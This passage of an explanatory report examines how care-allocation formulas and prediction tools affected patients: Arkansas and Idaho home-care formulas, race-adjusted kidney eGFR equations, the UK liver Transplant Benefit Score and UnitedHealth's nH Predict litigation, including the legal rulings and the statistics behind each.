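Fries denied that leaving out diabetes was an error, and New York used the same version. But in a report to Arkansas he estimated that the omission had disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries, and he called the more widely used version a slightly better match for the state.

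Fries had checked the result without a computer, so a person could follow the formula, although a layperson would have struggled with it. But the head of the division responsible and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of no one in the department who could explain it.

This also made appeals nearly useless. De Liban told Lecher that of 196 people who appealed at one point before the ruling, nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. A woman could argue that a nurse had scored her wrongly, but she had no way to discover that the software had ignored her diabetes. When officials later discussed the cerebral palsy error by email, some suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. Another replied that compensating them felt like the right thing to do.

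### Cuts that were not mistakes

The two coding problems cannot account for all the lost hours. If the programme had about 8,500 members, 19% of them is roughly 1,600 people. The cerebral palsy error adds as many as 1,000, for a total of up to 2,600. That leaves more than 1,000 of the 4,000 people who lost hours. This is a rough estimate, since other errors may have gone unnoticed, but it suggests many people lost hours because the formula worked as the state intended.

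InterRAI's research determined how much care one group should get relative to another, but Arkansas chose the actual number of hours. In simplified form,

hours = *k* × *w*,

where *w* is a group's relative need and *k* is the number of hours the state allows for each unit of need. If *k* is 10, a group with a weight of 3 gets 30 hours a week. If the state sets *k* at 8, the same group gets 24, even if every answer and every line of code is correct. A coding error puts someone in the wrong group, whereas a low *k* reduces everyone's care.

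The choice of hours was therefore partly a spending decision. The department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours, so outsiders could not check whether the hours reflected people's needs. The new rules allowed up to 81 hours a week, but nobody had qualified for that many by September 2016. Most people were limited to fewer than 40, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

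A cut does not always harm the recipient, because a nurse may have granted more hours than the person needed. But for someone who cannot leave her bed alone, losing 24 hours a week at once is dangerous unless family or friends can provide the missing care. Fries said he advises states to preserve existing recipients' hours or reduce them gradually, and to give staff some discretion to adjust the results. He said Arkansas ignored this advice.

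### Consistency between assessors

Arkansas defended the formula as more objective than nurses, whose decisions it considered open to favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of favouritism. The Arkansas Department of Human Services also says the federal Medicaid agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that, during the later lawsuit, the federal agency told Arkansas it would not approve a return to nurses' discretion.

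Consistency is a serious argument for a formula, which gives the same hours to everyone with the same answers. One nurse might give a person 35 hours and another might give the same person 50, much as the British lender's examiners differed over similar loan applicants.

However, the formula does not ensure that two nurses record the same answers. De Liban said that people whose condition had not changed got wildly different scores at different assessments, though Fries said studies suggest this is rare. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. When one point moves someone into another group, a small disagreement between nurses can cause a large difference in care, which the nurses can no longer correct.

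### Idaho's secret sum

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget, which limits the services they can buy. An assessor visits, fills in a six-page form about the person's needs and enters the answers into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet starts with a fixed amount, then adds or subtracts money for each answer. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho gives part of the calculation for a woman identified as K.C.

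| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | | $24,476.75 |
| Her age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Her living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

The software made further adjustments before setting her final budget, but anyone with the list of amounts could have checked the total with a calculator.

In July 2011 Idaho changed the starting amount, the factors and their weights in its home-care budget formula. Many people's budgets fell, and their letters gave the new figure without explaining why it was lower, according to a case summary by Midpage (2015). The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that some budgets fell by as much as 42%. A client of Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, saw his budget drop from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor had noted that he would lose skills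 and independence if his services were reduced.

Eppink wrote to ask how Idaho turned assessments into budgets. The state's lawyers replied that the system was a trade secret, as Eppink (2023) later told a US Senate committee. Idaho had built the formula itself and was using it to distribute public money, so it had little basis for claiming, as a lender might, that disclosure would help a competitor take its customers.

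### What the records showed

The ACLU sued in 2012, and the evidence in the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, showed how Idaho had built the formula. The state began with the records of 3,512 participants. It threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong, and another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in its systems. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The state's statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original total.

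Idaho argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound formula, which might be true if the missing records had been a random selection. But one region was substantially underrepresented because its record-keeping had changed, and a larger sample with the same gap would not have fixed that. Judge Lynn Winmill also reasoned that, with so many known errors, there were probably others that nobody had found.

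Idaho's own officials estimated that the formula gave between 10% and 15% of participants too little money. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed, but that did not help those whose budgets were too small. The state knew it needed to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never counted how many people received inadequate budgets. One manager said lawyers had advised the state to stop testing the formula while the lawsuit continued.

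Idaho had once let staff reconsider the formula's results, but had since abolished this review. Staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. As with appealed insurance denials, that rate can't be applied to the cases nobody reviewed, but it suggests that the formula often missed needs that a person could see.

The appeals that remained required a participant to show that she needed more money for her "health and safety", a phrase the state had never defined. If a manager turned her down, the manager gave no reasons. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not specifically pay anyone to help them appeal. Eppink told The Markup that officials hearing appeals would say they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula.

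### Due process as a route to disclosure

The US Constitution bars the government from taking away someone's property without due process, which includes a fair chance to object. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the Idaho participants' benefits counted as property. Judges decide which procedures due process requires by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

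Winmill applied this test to a booklet that assessors used to score participants' abilities. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and assessors copied and added the scores by hand. Participants could look at parts of the booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing. The publisher said copying would reduce its sales and people who knew the questions could prepare for them. Winmill held that the risk of uncorrected mistakes outweighed these concerns, which a court could address by releasing only the relevant pages and restricting their use.

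In March 2016 he ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He ordered Idaho to produce plans to improve and test it, define "health and safety", show the booklet to people who appealed, and make sure each of them had a competent helper. Under a partial settlement he provisionally approved the same day, participants and the public gained the right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods and models.

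He also rejected Idaho's third attempt at a letter explaining budget cuts. An assessor could tick a box on the letter to say that she had "observed or verified" a change. If she relied on someone else's opinion that a man could now dress himself, he would not learn from the letter whose opinion it was or how to dispute it.

The same constitutional argument was less effective in Arkansas. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the state had failed to explain the cut to Jacobs's hours properly, but rejected her claim that it had no clear standards for allocating hours. The state began listing in its letters which of a person's answers had changed since the previous year, but it then reintroduced the formula and cut Dobbs's hours again.

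A challenge under state law was more effective. Arkansas had to notify the public before adopting the formula, and in May 2018 a state judge found that its notice had not disclosed the nature and importance of the change. He barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly.

Due process binds governments, so it would not have helped the people Earnest or Goldman Sachs scored. People who sue private insurers over coverage denials usually have to rely on discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial.

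### What replaced the formulas

Arkansas introduced a different assessment in 2019, run by Optum, the company behind the care-management score. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer for the recipients, calls the new system less technically complex but says the assessment found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal.

One of them, Ginger Elder, received notice of the decision in March 2019. The state withdrew it in June 2020 and gave her about 30 hours of care a week, according to *Elder v. Putnam* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021). She and the other plaintiffs argued that this did not make up for the care she had gone without. In 2023 the state agreed to change its procedures and to pay $460,000 to settle a case over such cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023).

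In Idaho, court orders protected people's budgets while the case continued. One order restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*. The state agreed in 2016 to develop a new system with participants and their families. It considered an assessment used in 20 other states, but its publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. Idaho asked the court for permission to withhold the manual, and a judge refused in 2023.

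In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who oversees compliance, to speed up the work. As of November 2025, nearly ten years after Winmill struck down the formula, Idaho still had no fair replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

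## Published formulas for allocating kidneys and livers

People in Idaho had to sue to find out how the state set their care budgets. By contrast, anyone could look up the formulas that help decide who gets a donated kidney in the United States or a donated liver in the United Kingdom. Even so, the kidney formula disadvantaged Black patients and the liver formula disadvantaged younger patients.

### How a blood test sets a place in the queue

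Healthy kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood. Measuring how fast they filter directly requires a tracer substance, so doctors usually estimate the rate from the creatinine in a blood sample and the patient's age and sex. This estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is given in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, and a lower number means worse kidney function.

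An American adult can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once her eGFR falls to 20 or below, or once she starts dialysis. Waiting time is one of the most important factors in who gets a kidney. The wait averages three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), so starting late can harm a patient.

From 1999, a widely used equation multiplied the estimate of kidney function by 1.21 if the patient was Black. Its successor, published in 2009, used 1.159. The developers of the 2009 equation fitted it to data on thousands of people from ten studies and tested it on another 3,896, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023). They included the multiplier because Black participants had higher directly measured filtration rates, on average, than other participants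 with the same creatinine level. Earlier researchers had attributed such differences to greater muscle mass, an explanation that HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls a misconception and a stereotype.

The table gives the eGFR for a 45-year-old man with 3.8 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, calculated with the 2009 equation and with the 2021 equation that replaced it.

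| Equation | His eGFR | Low enough for waiting time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, if he is not Black | 18.0 | Yes |
| 2009, if he is Black | 20.9 | No |
| 2021, whatever his race | 19.1 | Yes |

With the 2009 multiplier, a Black patient's eGFR reached 20 only when the same equation would have given a patient of another race about 17.3. If his eGFR was falling by 2 points a year, he reached 20 about 16 months later. He might also see a specialist later because his results looked better. Patients of other races benefited because they were competing with him for the same kidneys.

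### One equation for everyone

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, which represents kidney specialists, set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. Its members included two African American patients. After ten months it unanimously recommended a new equation, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities*. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre, the version given in *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* simplifies to

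eGFR = 142 × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ ÷ (*C* / 0.9)¹·²,

where *C* is his creatinine level. For women, the equation uses slightly different numbers.

The developers refitted the equation to everyone together instead of just deleting the multiplier, so the new estimate falls between the two old ones. The change helps Black patients reach the threshold sooner but makes some others wait longer. For example, a 45-year-old white man whose eGFR was 19.5 under the old equation would have an eGFR of about 20.6 under the new one and would no longer qualify.

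Researchers disagree about how much leaving out race reduced accuracy. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests for people with diabetes, the new equation tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black people and overestimate it in others, and the 2009 equation is more accurate for people who are not Black. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies. Inker and colleagues found that the refitted equation placed people in the right stage of kidney disease about as often as before, with a modest remaining bias. Hsu and colleagues found that leaving out race made estimates less accurate, even after they accounted for other influences on creatinine.

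These findings suggest that the multiplier had some basis in data, contrary to the common account. But a correction that suits a group on average can still be wrong for many of its members, and this one raised a person's estimate by 16% based on a racial label. Both studies support measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, as a better solution. Estimates based on it are about equally accurate whether or not the equation includes race. The task force recommended using it more widely alongside creatinine.

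### Giving back lost time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022. The ban did not help people who had already joined the waiting list late. OPTN first proposed letting hospitals choose whether to correct their patients' waiting times, according to its *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. The final policy made these corrections compulsory. It took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave hospitals a year to review everyone on their lists, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

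To restore a Black patient's waiting time, the hospital had to find an old test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. The network then backdated it to the date of that test, according to SRTR, the national registry of transplant patients.

By the end of the first year, 14,701 people had regained waiting time, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Revised equation moves thousands of Black Americans higher on kidney transplant waitlist*. By June 2025 the total was 21,119. Half of them gained at least 1.7 years, and one gained more than 21. Together they regained 51,061 years, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), which describes a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues.

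Fewer than one in three Black candidates had any waiting time restored, which surprised Khazanchi. Some had never had a kidney test before their kidneys failed, so the equation had not delayed them. Others may not have had time restored because their hospital lacked the staff to find old results from other laboratories and health systems.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a hospital that identified 274 Black patients as eligible for a correction. Only 109 received one. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the waiting list and nine had died. The correction therefore worked best for people whose earlier care was documented, and probably missed some of those who had the most trouble getting care.

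In *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, a briefing for the network's board, Poff (2025) warned that some hospitals might not be telling patients whether they qualified or whether a request had succeeded. Several professional committees objected to notifying past patients because of the work involved. The board approved the stricter rules anyway, effective September 2025 (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025). Hospitals must now tell every candidate whether they found supporting records and submitted a request, and must pass on the network's answer within ten business days.

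Restored time also does not compensate anyone for years already spent on dialysis. In February 2026 a court allowed a Black veteran to pursue a civil-rights suit against the United Network for Organ Sharing over his delayed transplant (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). The non-profit has run the transplant network for the government.

### Whether more Black patients got kidneys

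By June 2025, 7,484 of the people who got time back had received a kidney. Some of them would have had a transplant anyway, so Khazanchi and colleagues compared the trend in transplant rates before and after January 2023. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then fell by 0.1 per 1,000 each month. At that pace, it would take more than four years to lose the initial increase, and the rate for other candidates was falling equally fast.

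Official figures support this, with some complications. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares people who joined the list in the year before the July 2022 ban with those who joined in the year after. The table shows their chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor within a year.

| Group | Joined before the ban | Joined after the ban | Change (percentage points) |
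|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | +3.2 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | +3.3 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | +1.2 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | +0.9 |

Asian candidates gained as much as Black candidates even though the waiting-time policy did not benefit them, so the new rules may not explain all of the improvement for Black candidates. Li also found that the death rate on the waiting list fell from 5.1 to 4.3 per 100 patient-years among Black candidates, but it fell in every other group too.

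The timing of transplants is stronger evidence that the policies worked. The share of Black recipients who got a kidney before they needed dialysis rose from 11.5% in the two years before the ban to 15% in the two years after. A lower eGFR should help these patients, since people on dialysis qualify for waiting time whatever their eGFR.

Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in the transplant rate for other candidates. L. Ebony Boulware, a co-author of the review of race in kidney equations, wrote in a commentary that this suggests the policy did not harm them. But the supply of kidneys was growing at the time. Li counted 49,296 transplants in the two years before the ban and 54,621 in the two years after. If a kidney goes to someone who has been credited with more waiting time, the person who was next in line has to wait for another. Growth in supply can hide that delay without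 removing it, though the people who wait longer had previously gained from a rule that held others back.

The gain may not continue. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, described the policy to HCPLive as the repayment of a historical debt. Patients still have to get onto the list, and many never do because of money or other obstacles that a formula cannot remove.

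### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

The British liver score instead ranks patients by how much a transplant would extend their lives. Before 2018 the UK offered livers to hospitals by geographic zone, and each hospital chose a patient mainly by need. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in simulations of several ways of sharing livers nationally, ranking patients by this benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and saved the most years of life. Since March 2018 the UK has used this approach for most patients when a donor has died through loss of brain function.

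The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains. One statistical model predicts how long the patient will survive on the waiting list, and another predicts how long she will survive with this particular liver. The score is the difference over the next five years:

benefit = expected days alive with the transplant − expected days alive without it.

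Someone who would die within weeks without a transplant and live for at least five years with one would score close to the maximum of about 1,826 days. If the same person would live two years without a transplant, the score would be about 730 days lower.

### Why counting five years favours older patients

Suppose Alan, who is 62, would live one year without a transplant and 12 years with one, while Beth, who is 32, would live three years without one and 30 years with one.

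| Years counted | Alan's benefit | Beth's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 20 | 11 years | 17 years |

Alan gains twice as much as Beth over five years, but Beth gains considerably more over 20. The five-year calculation leaves out most of the benefit a young person could get from a transplant, while still counting in full her ability to survive longer without one.

There are good reasons to count only five years. Doctors have less evidence about survival beyond that, so longer predictions would be less reliable. Alan's need is also more urgent. Beth may get another chance, but only if she scores high enough before she becomes too ill for surgery.

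In 2024 researchers tested the effect of age using simulated data and the records of 2,093 patients at Edinburgh's liver transplant unit. Patients under 50 were as ill as those aged 60 or older on the standard British measure of liver disease, but the two groups had very different allocation scores.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
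| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival with a transplant is capped at five years, and both groups come close to that maximum. The prediction therefore leaves out the decades younger patients might live beyond it. Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant.

That expectation may be wrong, because the selective labels problem applies here too. Once a patient gets a liver, nobody can observe how long she would have lived without it. If hospitals used to give livers quickly to the sickest young patients, the young patients left on the waiting list would have been unusually healthy, and a model trained on their records would overestimate how long young people can wait. The researchers warned that biases in waiting-list data and limited follow-up might make the predictions less accurate,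 but did not establish how much of the gap these problems explained.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, has said that nobody under 45 can score high enough to get priority, however ill they are (quoted from the Financial Times in AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). The Edinburgh results are a little less absolute, showing that many younger patients would have needed extremely severe disease to have a good chance of an offer, while an older patient could reach the same score before being ill enough to meet the usual minimum for a transplant. The American system and Eurotransplant, which covers several European countries, favoured neither age group.

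### The argument in The Lancet

In a 2023 letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues warned that the score was producing implausible results five years after it came into use. They called for transparency so that patients and doctors could understand the basis for a decision.

That July, surgeons and liver specialists in Leeds and London, not the transplant authority, replied in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that the score had reduced deaths, and defended its treatment of young people with liver cancer, who often have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant if the cancer returns. They called transplantation "a zero-sum game" because there are too few livers for everyone, so helping one patient means harming another.

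The record since 2018 supports part of that defence. Short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, and death rates became more equal across age groups. Older patients received livers that would previously have gone to younger ones. But a count of deaths gives the death of a 30-year-old the same weight as that of a 65-year-old, so if the aim is to save as many years of life as possible, the fall in deaths does not show that the score has achieved it.

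Attia and colleagues complained about the age pattern, but it was still present when the Edinburgh study appeared in May 2024. Doctors can partly compensate for it when they allocate livers outside the scoring scheme, if they know how age affects the score.

### What publication achieved

Publishing the formulas let outsiders find both problems. American laboratories commonly printed two eGFR results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so any doctor or patient who read the report could see that race changed the number. Medical students, especially Black students, led the campaign that persuaded the University of Washington's health system to drop the adjustment, according to AJMC, a health-care news outlet.

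Even so, 23 years passed between the first race-adjusted equation and the transplant network's ban. Doctors could see the multiplier all along, but many accepted the biological explanation for it. The delay came from disagreement about whether the rule was justified, and publishing the formula was not enough to resolve that.

Publishing the equation helped more once the network had decided to make amends. Because the equation was public and simple, a hospital could take an old creatinine result, recalculate the eGFR and find the date when a patient should have qualified. A secret or frequently changing model would have made that much harder. Arkansas could not have recalculated its home-care recipients' hours as fully, because it had lost the data used to set them.

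Patients could understand the kidney problem without mathematics. OPTN told them in a leaflet that the race-based test "makes Black patients' kidney function look better than it is". But they still depended on their hospital to look for the old results that would prove they had lost time.

The liver score is harder to follow, with 28 inputs and two survival models. A patient named Meredith used a researcher's app to discover how the score treated younger people. AI Snake Oil argues from her experience that patients can understand how such a system behaves without understanding its internals, because each cares mainly about one result. But the score had her age right, so she had no mistake to correct and could only argue that the formula should treat age differently.

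## nH Predict and the end of coverage for nursing-home rehabilitation

After a stroke or a bad fall, many older Americans go from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Patients with Medicare Advantage depend on their insurer to keep paying for the stay. Since July 2019, UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long some of these patients will stay. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth in a Minnesota court, alleging that it let the tool decide when coverage ended. UnitedHealth says that only doctors refuse coverage. No court has yet decided who is right.

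### How UnitedHealth reviews a stay

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and made it part of Optum, which produced the care-management score. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million.

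According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool predicts how long a patient will stay, how much function she will regain, how much therapy she will get, how much help she will need at home and whether she may have to return to hospital. It also reports where similar patients went after their stays.

Most users of these estimates are care coordinators, usually nurses or physical therapists. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and about 122 doctors whom it calls medical directors. A coordinator uses the prediction to plan the patient's discharge, for instance by arranging safety equipment at home, and to help choose a date for reviewing the case. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home. She can extend coverage but cannot refuse it, so if she doubts that the patient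 still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director.

The medical director applies Medicare's rules, which allow coverage of a nursing-home stay only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. UnitedHealth says the medical directors do not rely on nH Predict.

Even if that is true, the prediction can affect when coverage ends. Suppose two women each need 20 days of care, but the tool predicts 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If the coordinator follows these predictions, the first woman's case comes up for review on day 14, when a doctor might wrongly decide she is ready to leave. The second woman's case doesn't come up for review until day 21, after she has recovered.

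### What the patients allege

The plaintiffs say that, in practice, the prediction determined when coverage ended. They allege, based on reporting by the health-news outlet STAT, that naviHealth told employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, attributes the 1% target for 2023 to naviHealth's internal documents.

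One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across many patients. If so, a coordinator could let one patient stay longer than predicted but would need to offset that with shorter stays for other patients.

Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of care that July and then stopped, although his physical therapist was still noting weakness and limited movement. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to keep him in the nursing home until he died a year later.

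*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) points out that UnitedHealth ended coverage for most of the plaintiffs after 8 to 19 days. The plaintiffs' lawyers see the similarity as a sign that software was making the decisions. This is weak evidence, because the lawyers chose these plaintiffs, and doctors applying the same Medicare rules might also have ended coverage at about that point.

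Some of the refusals may not have involved nH Predict. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023. That November, the company refused to authorize rehabilitation for Darlene Buckner, who had just had open-heart surgery. She won her appeal the next day, but she had already gone home and needed a new referral, so she did not reach a nursing home until four days later. She says her condition worsened while she waited. If UnitedHealth's account is correct, the refusal may have harmed her, but nH Predict did not cause the refusal.

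### What the court has to decide

The patients brought seven claims under state law. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because the federal Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal fairly under a contract proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care, and the court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover.

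Patients normally have to complete Medicare's four-level appeals process before they sue. These patients had not, but Tunheim let them proceed. They had alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the final level so that no case reached a court. At that stage Tunheim had to assume the allegations were true, so his ruling does not confirm them.

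The plaintiffs could therefore win by proving that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of its clinical staff, without showing that the tool is inaccurate. Showing that its predictions are poor might not be enough if doctors read the files and made the decisions themselves, even if they decided badly.

This distinction also determined which documents UnitedHealth must produce. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of its internal AI review board, of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and of how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors. Some of these records go back to 2017, before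 UnitedHealth used the tool.

Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or the medical guidelines behind it, because she was not persuaded that they mattered to the contract claims. The material that UnitedHealth does hand over will not be publicly available, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

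An expert could still test the main allegation without the code, much as Obermeyer and colleagues tested the care-management score. She would need each patient's predicted discharge date, the date coverage ended and the medical records from that day. The most informative cases would be patients who plainly still needed daily care on their predicted date. If UnitedHealth usually kept paying for them, its account would look much stronger. Finding that coverage often ended on the predicted date would not be enough to confirm the allegation, because an accurate tool would produce the same pattern.

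### Progress since March 2026

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. The plaintiffs' next major step is to ask the court to let them represent everyone in the same position. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave them until 31 December 2026 to do so. Under that schedule, the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

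Those dates may slip. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs another month to name their experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. The court issued another scheduling order on 18 September, according to Georgetown Law, which tracks the case.

At the same September hearing, Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The defence matters because the plaintiffs want to measure their losses by how much members allegedly overpaid for their insurance. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members would not have paid as much for a plan had they known about nH Predict. As an alternative, they propose compensation for the broken promises themselves.

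The two measures could differ greatly. One plaintiff, Glennette Kell, paid $130 a month for her plan and says she spent about $10,000 on care that UnitedHealth refused to cover. Refunding a year's premiums would give her $1,560.

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used nH Predict and faces a similar suit. The *Memorandum Opinion & Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed part of that case and let the rest continue.

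### The "90% error rate"

The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it is wrong 90% of the time. In their complaint, the plaintiffs say "upon information and belief" that patients who appeal get more than 90% of denials reversed. Lawyers use that phrase for things their clients believe but cannot yet prove. The plaintiffs also say only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that number comes from a KFF study of a different kind of insurance, the plans individuals buy through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces.

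Even if both numbers were right, they would say almost nothing about how many denials were wrong. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the overturn rate, the share of those appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one confirms a correct decision, the share of all denials that were wrong, *w*, must lie somewhere in the range

*a* × *r* ≤ *w* ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*).

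The lower limit assumes that every unappealed denial was correct, and the upper limit assumes that they were all wrong. The table shows both limits for 10,000 denials, first using the plaintiffs' numbers and then using more relevant ones. In 2023, Medicare Advantage members appealed about 12% of prior authorization denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to figures Potter cites.

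| | Plaintiffs' figures | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,200 |
| Reversed | 18 | 960 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,800 |
| Fewest that could be wrong | 18 (0.18%) | 960 (9.6%) |
| Most that could be wrong | 9,998 (99.98%) | 9,760 (97.6%) |

The Medicare Advantage figures rule out a very low error rate if reversals are a fair guide to mistakes, but that assumption is shaky. A patient may win because her doctor sends in a record that the insurer had not seen. If UnitedHealth pays claims late in the appeals process to keep cases out of court, as the plaintiffs allege, those payments do not show that the original refusals were wrong.

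A failed appeal does not prove that a refusal was right. Carol Clemens lost her appeal to Livanta, an independent reviewer, in December 2023. According to the complaint, she still could not walk unaided or eat solid food. She went home on 3 January, fell three days later, and went to the emergency room with a brain bleed on 9 January.

Independent reviewers also rejected appeals by Kell and another plaintiff, Frank Perry. The 90% figure covers only appeals decided by the insurer or an administrative law judge. It leaves out independent reviews, which are normally the first step when patients appeal the end of coverage for a nursing-home stay.

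A high overturn rate also offers little protection to a patient who has to keep appealing. Kell won an appeal in September 2023, but UnitedHealth had issued another refusal the day before that decision, and she lost the next appeal in October. If a patient had an 80% chance of winning each appeal, and the results were independent, she would have about a 51% chance of winning three in a row.

### Why an accurate prediction can still cut care short

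The overturn rate measures how often the insurer's decisions are overturned, not how far nH Predict's predictions are from what happens to patients. Neither side's court filings give a figure for that prediction error.

Suppose five similar patients need 10, 13, 16, 20 and 31 days in a nursing home. Their average is 18 days, so 18 is a reasonable prediction for the next such patient. But if an insurer stopped paying for everyone after day 18, one of these five patients would be 2 days short and another 13 days short. The dispute over how UnitedHealth used nH Predict therefore matters more than the tool's average accuracy, because a prediction that is useful for planning is harmful when used as a limit.

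Training a model to predict the length of past stays may cause a further problem. Patients can leave a facility while they still need care because their insurer stops paying or their family runs out of money. A model trained on records of those stays could predict stays that are too short, just as the care-management score reproduced differences in spending. It is not publicly known whether nH Predict's developers corrected for this, and Elkins's order does not require UnitedHealth to produce the data that would show whether they did.

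### Checking a random sample of denials

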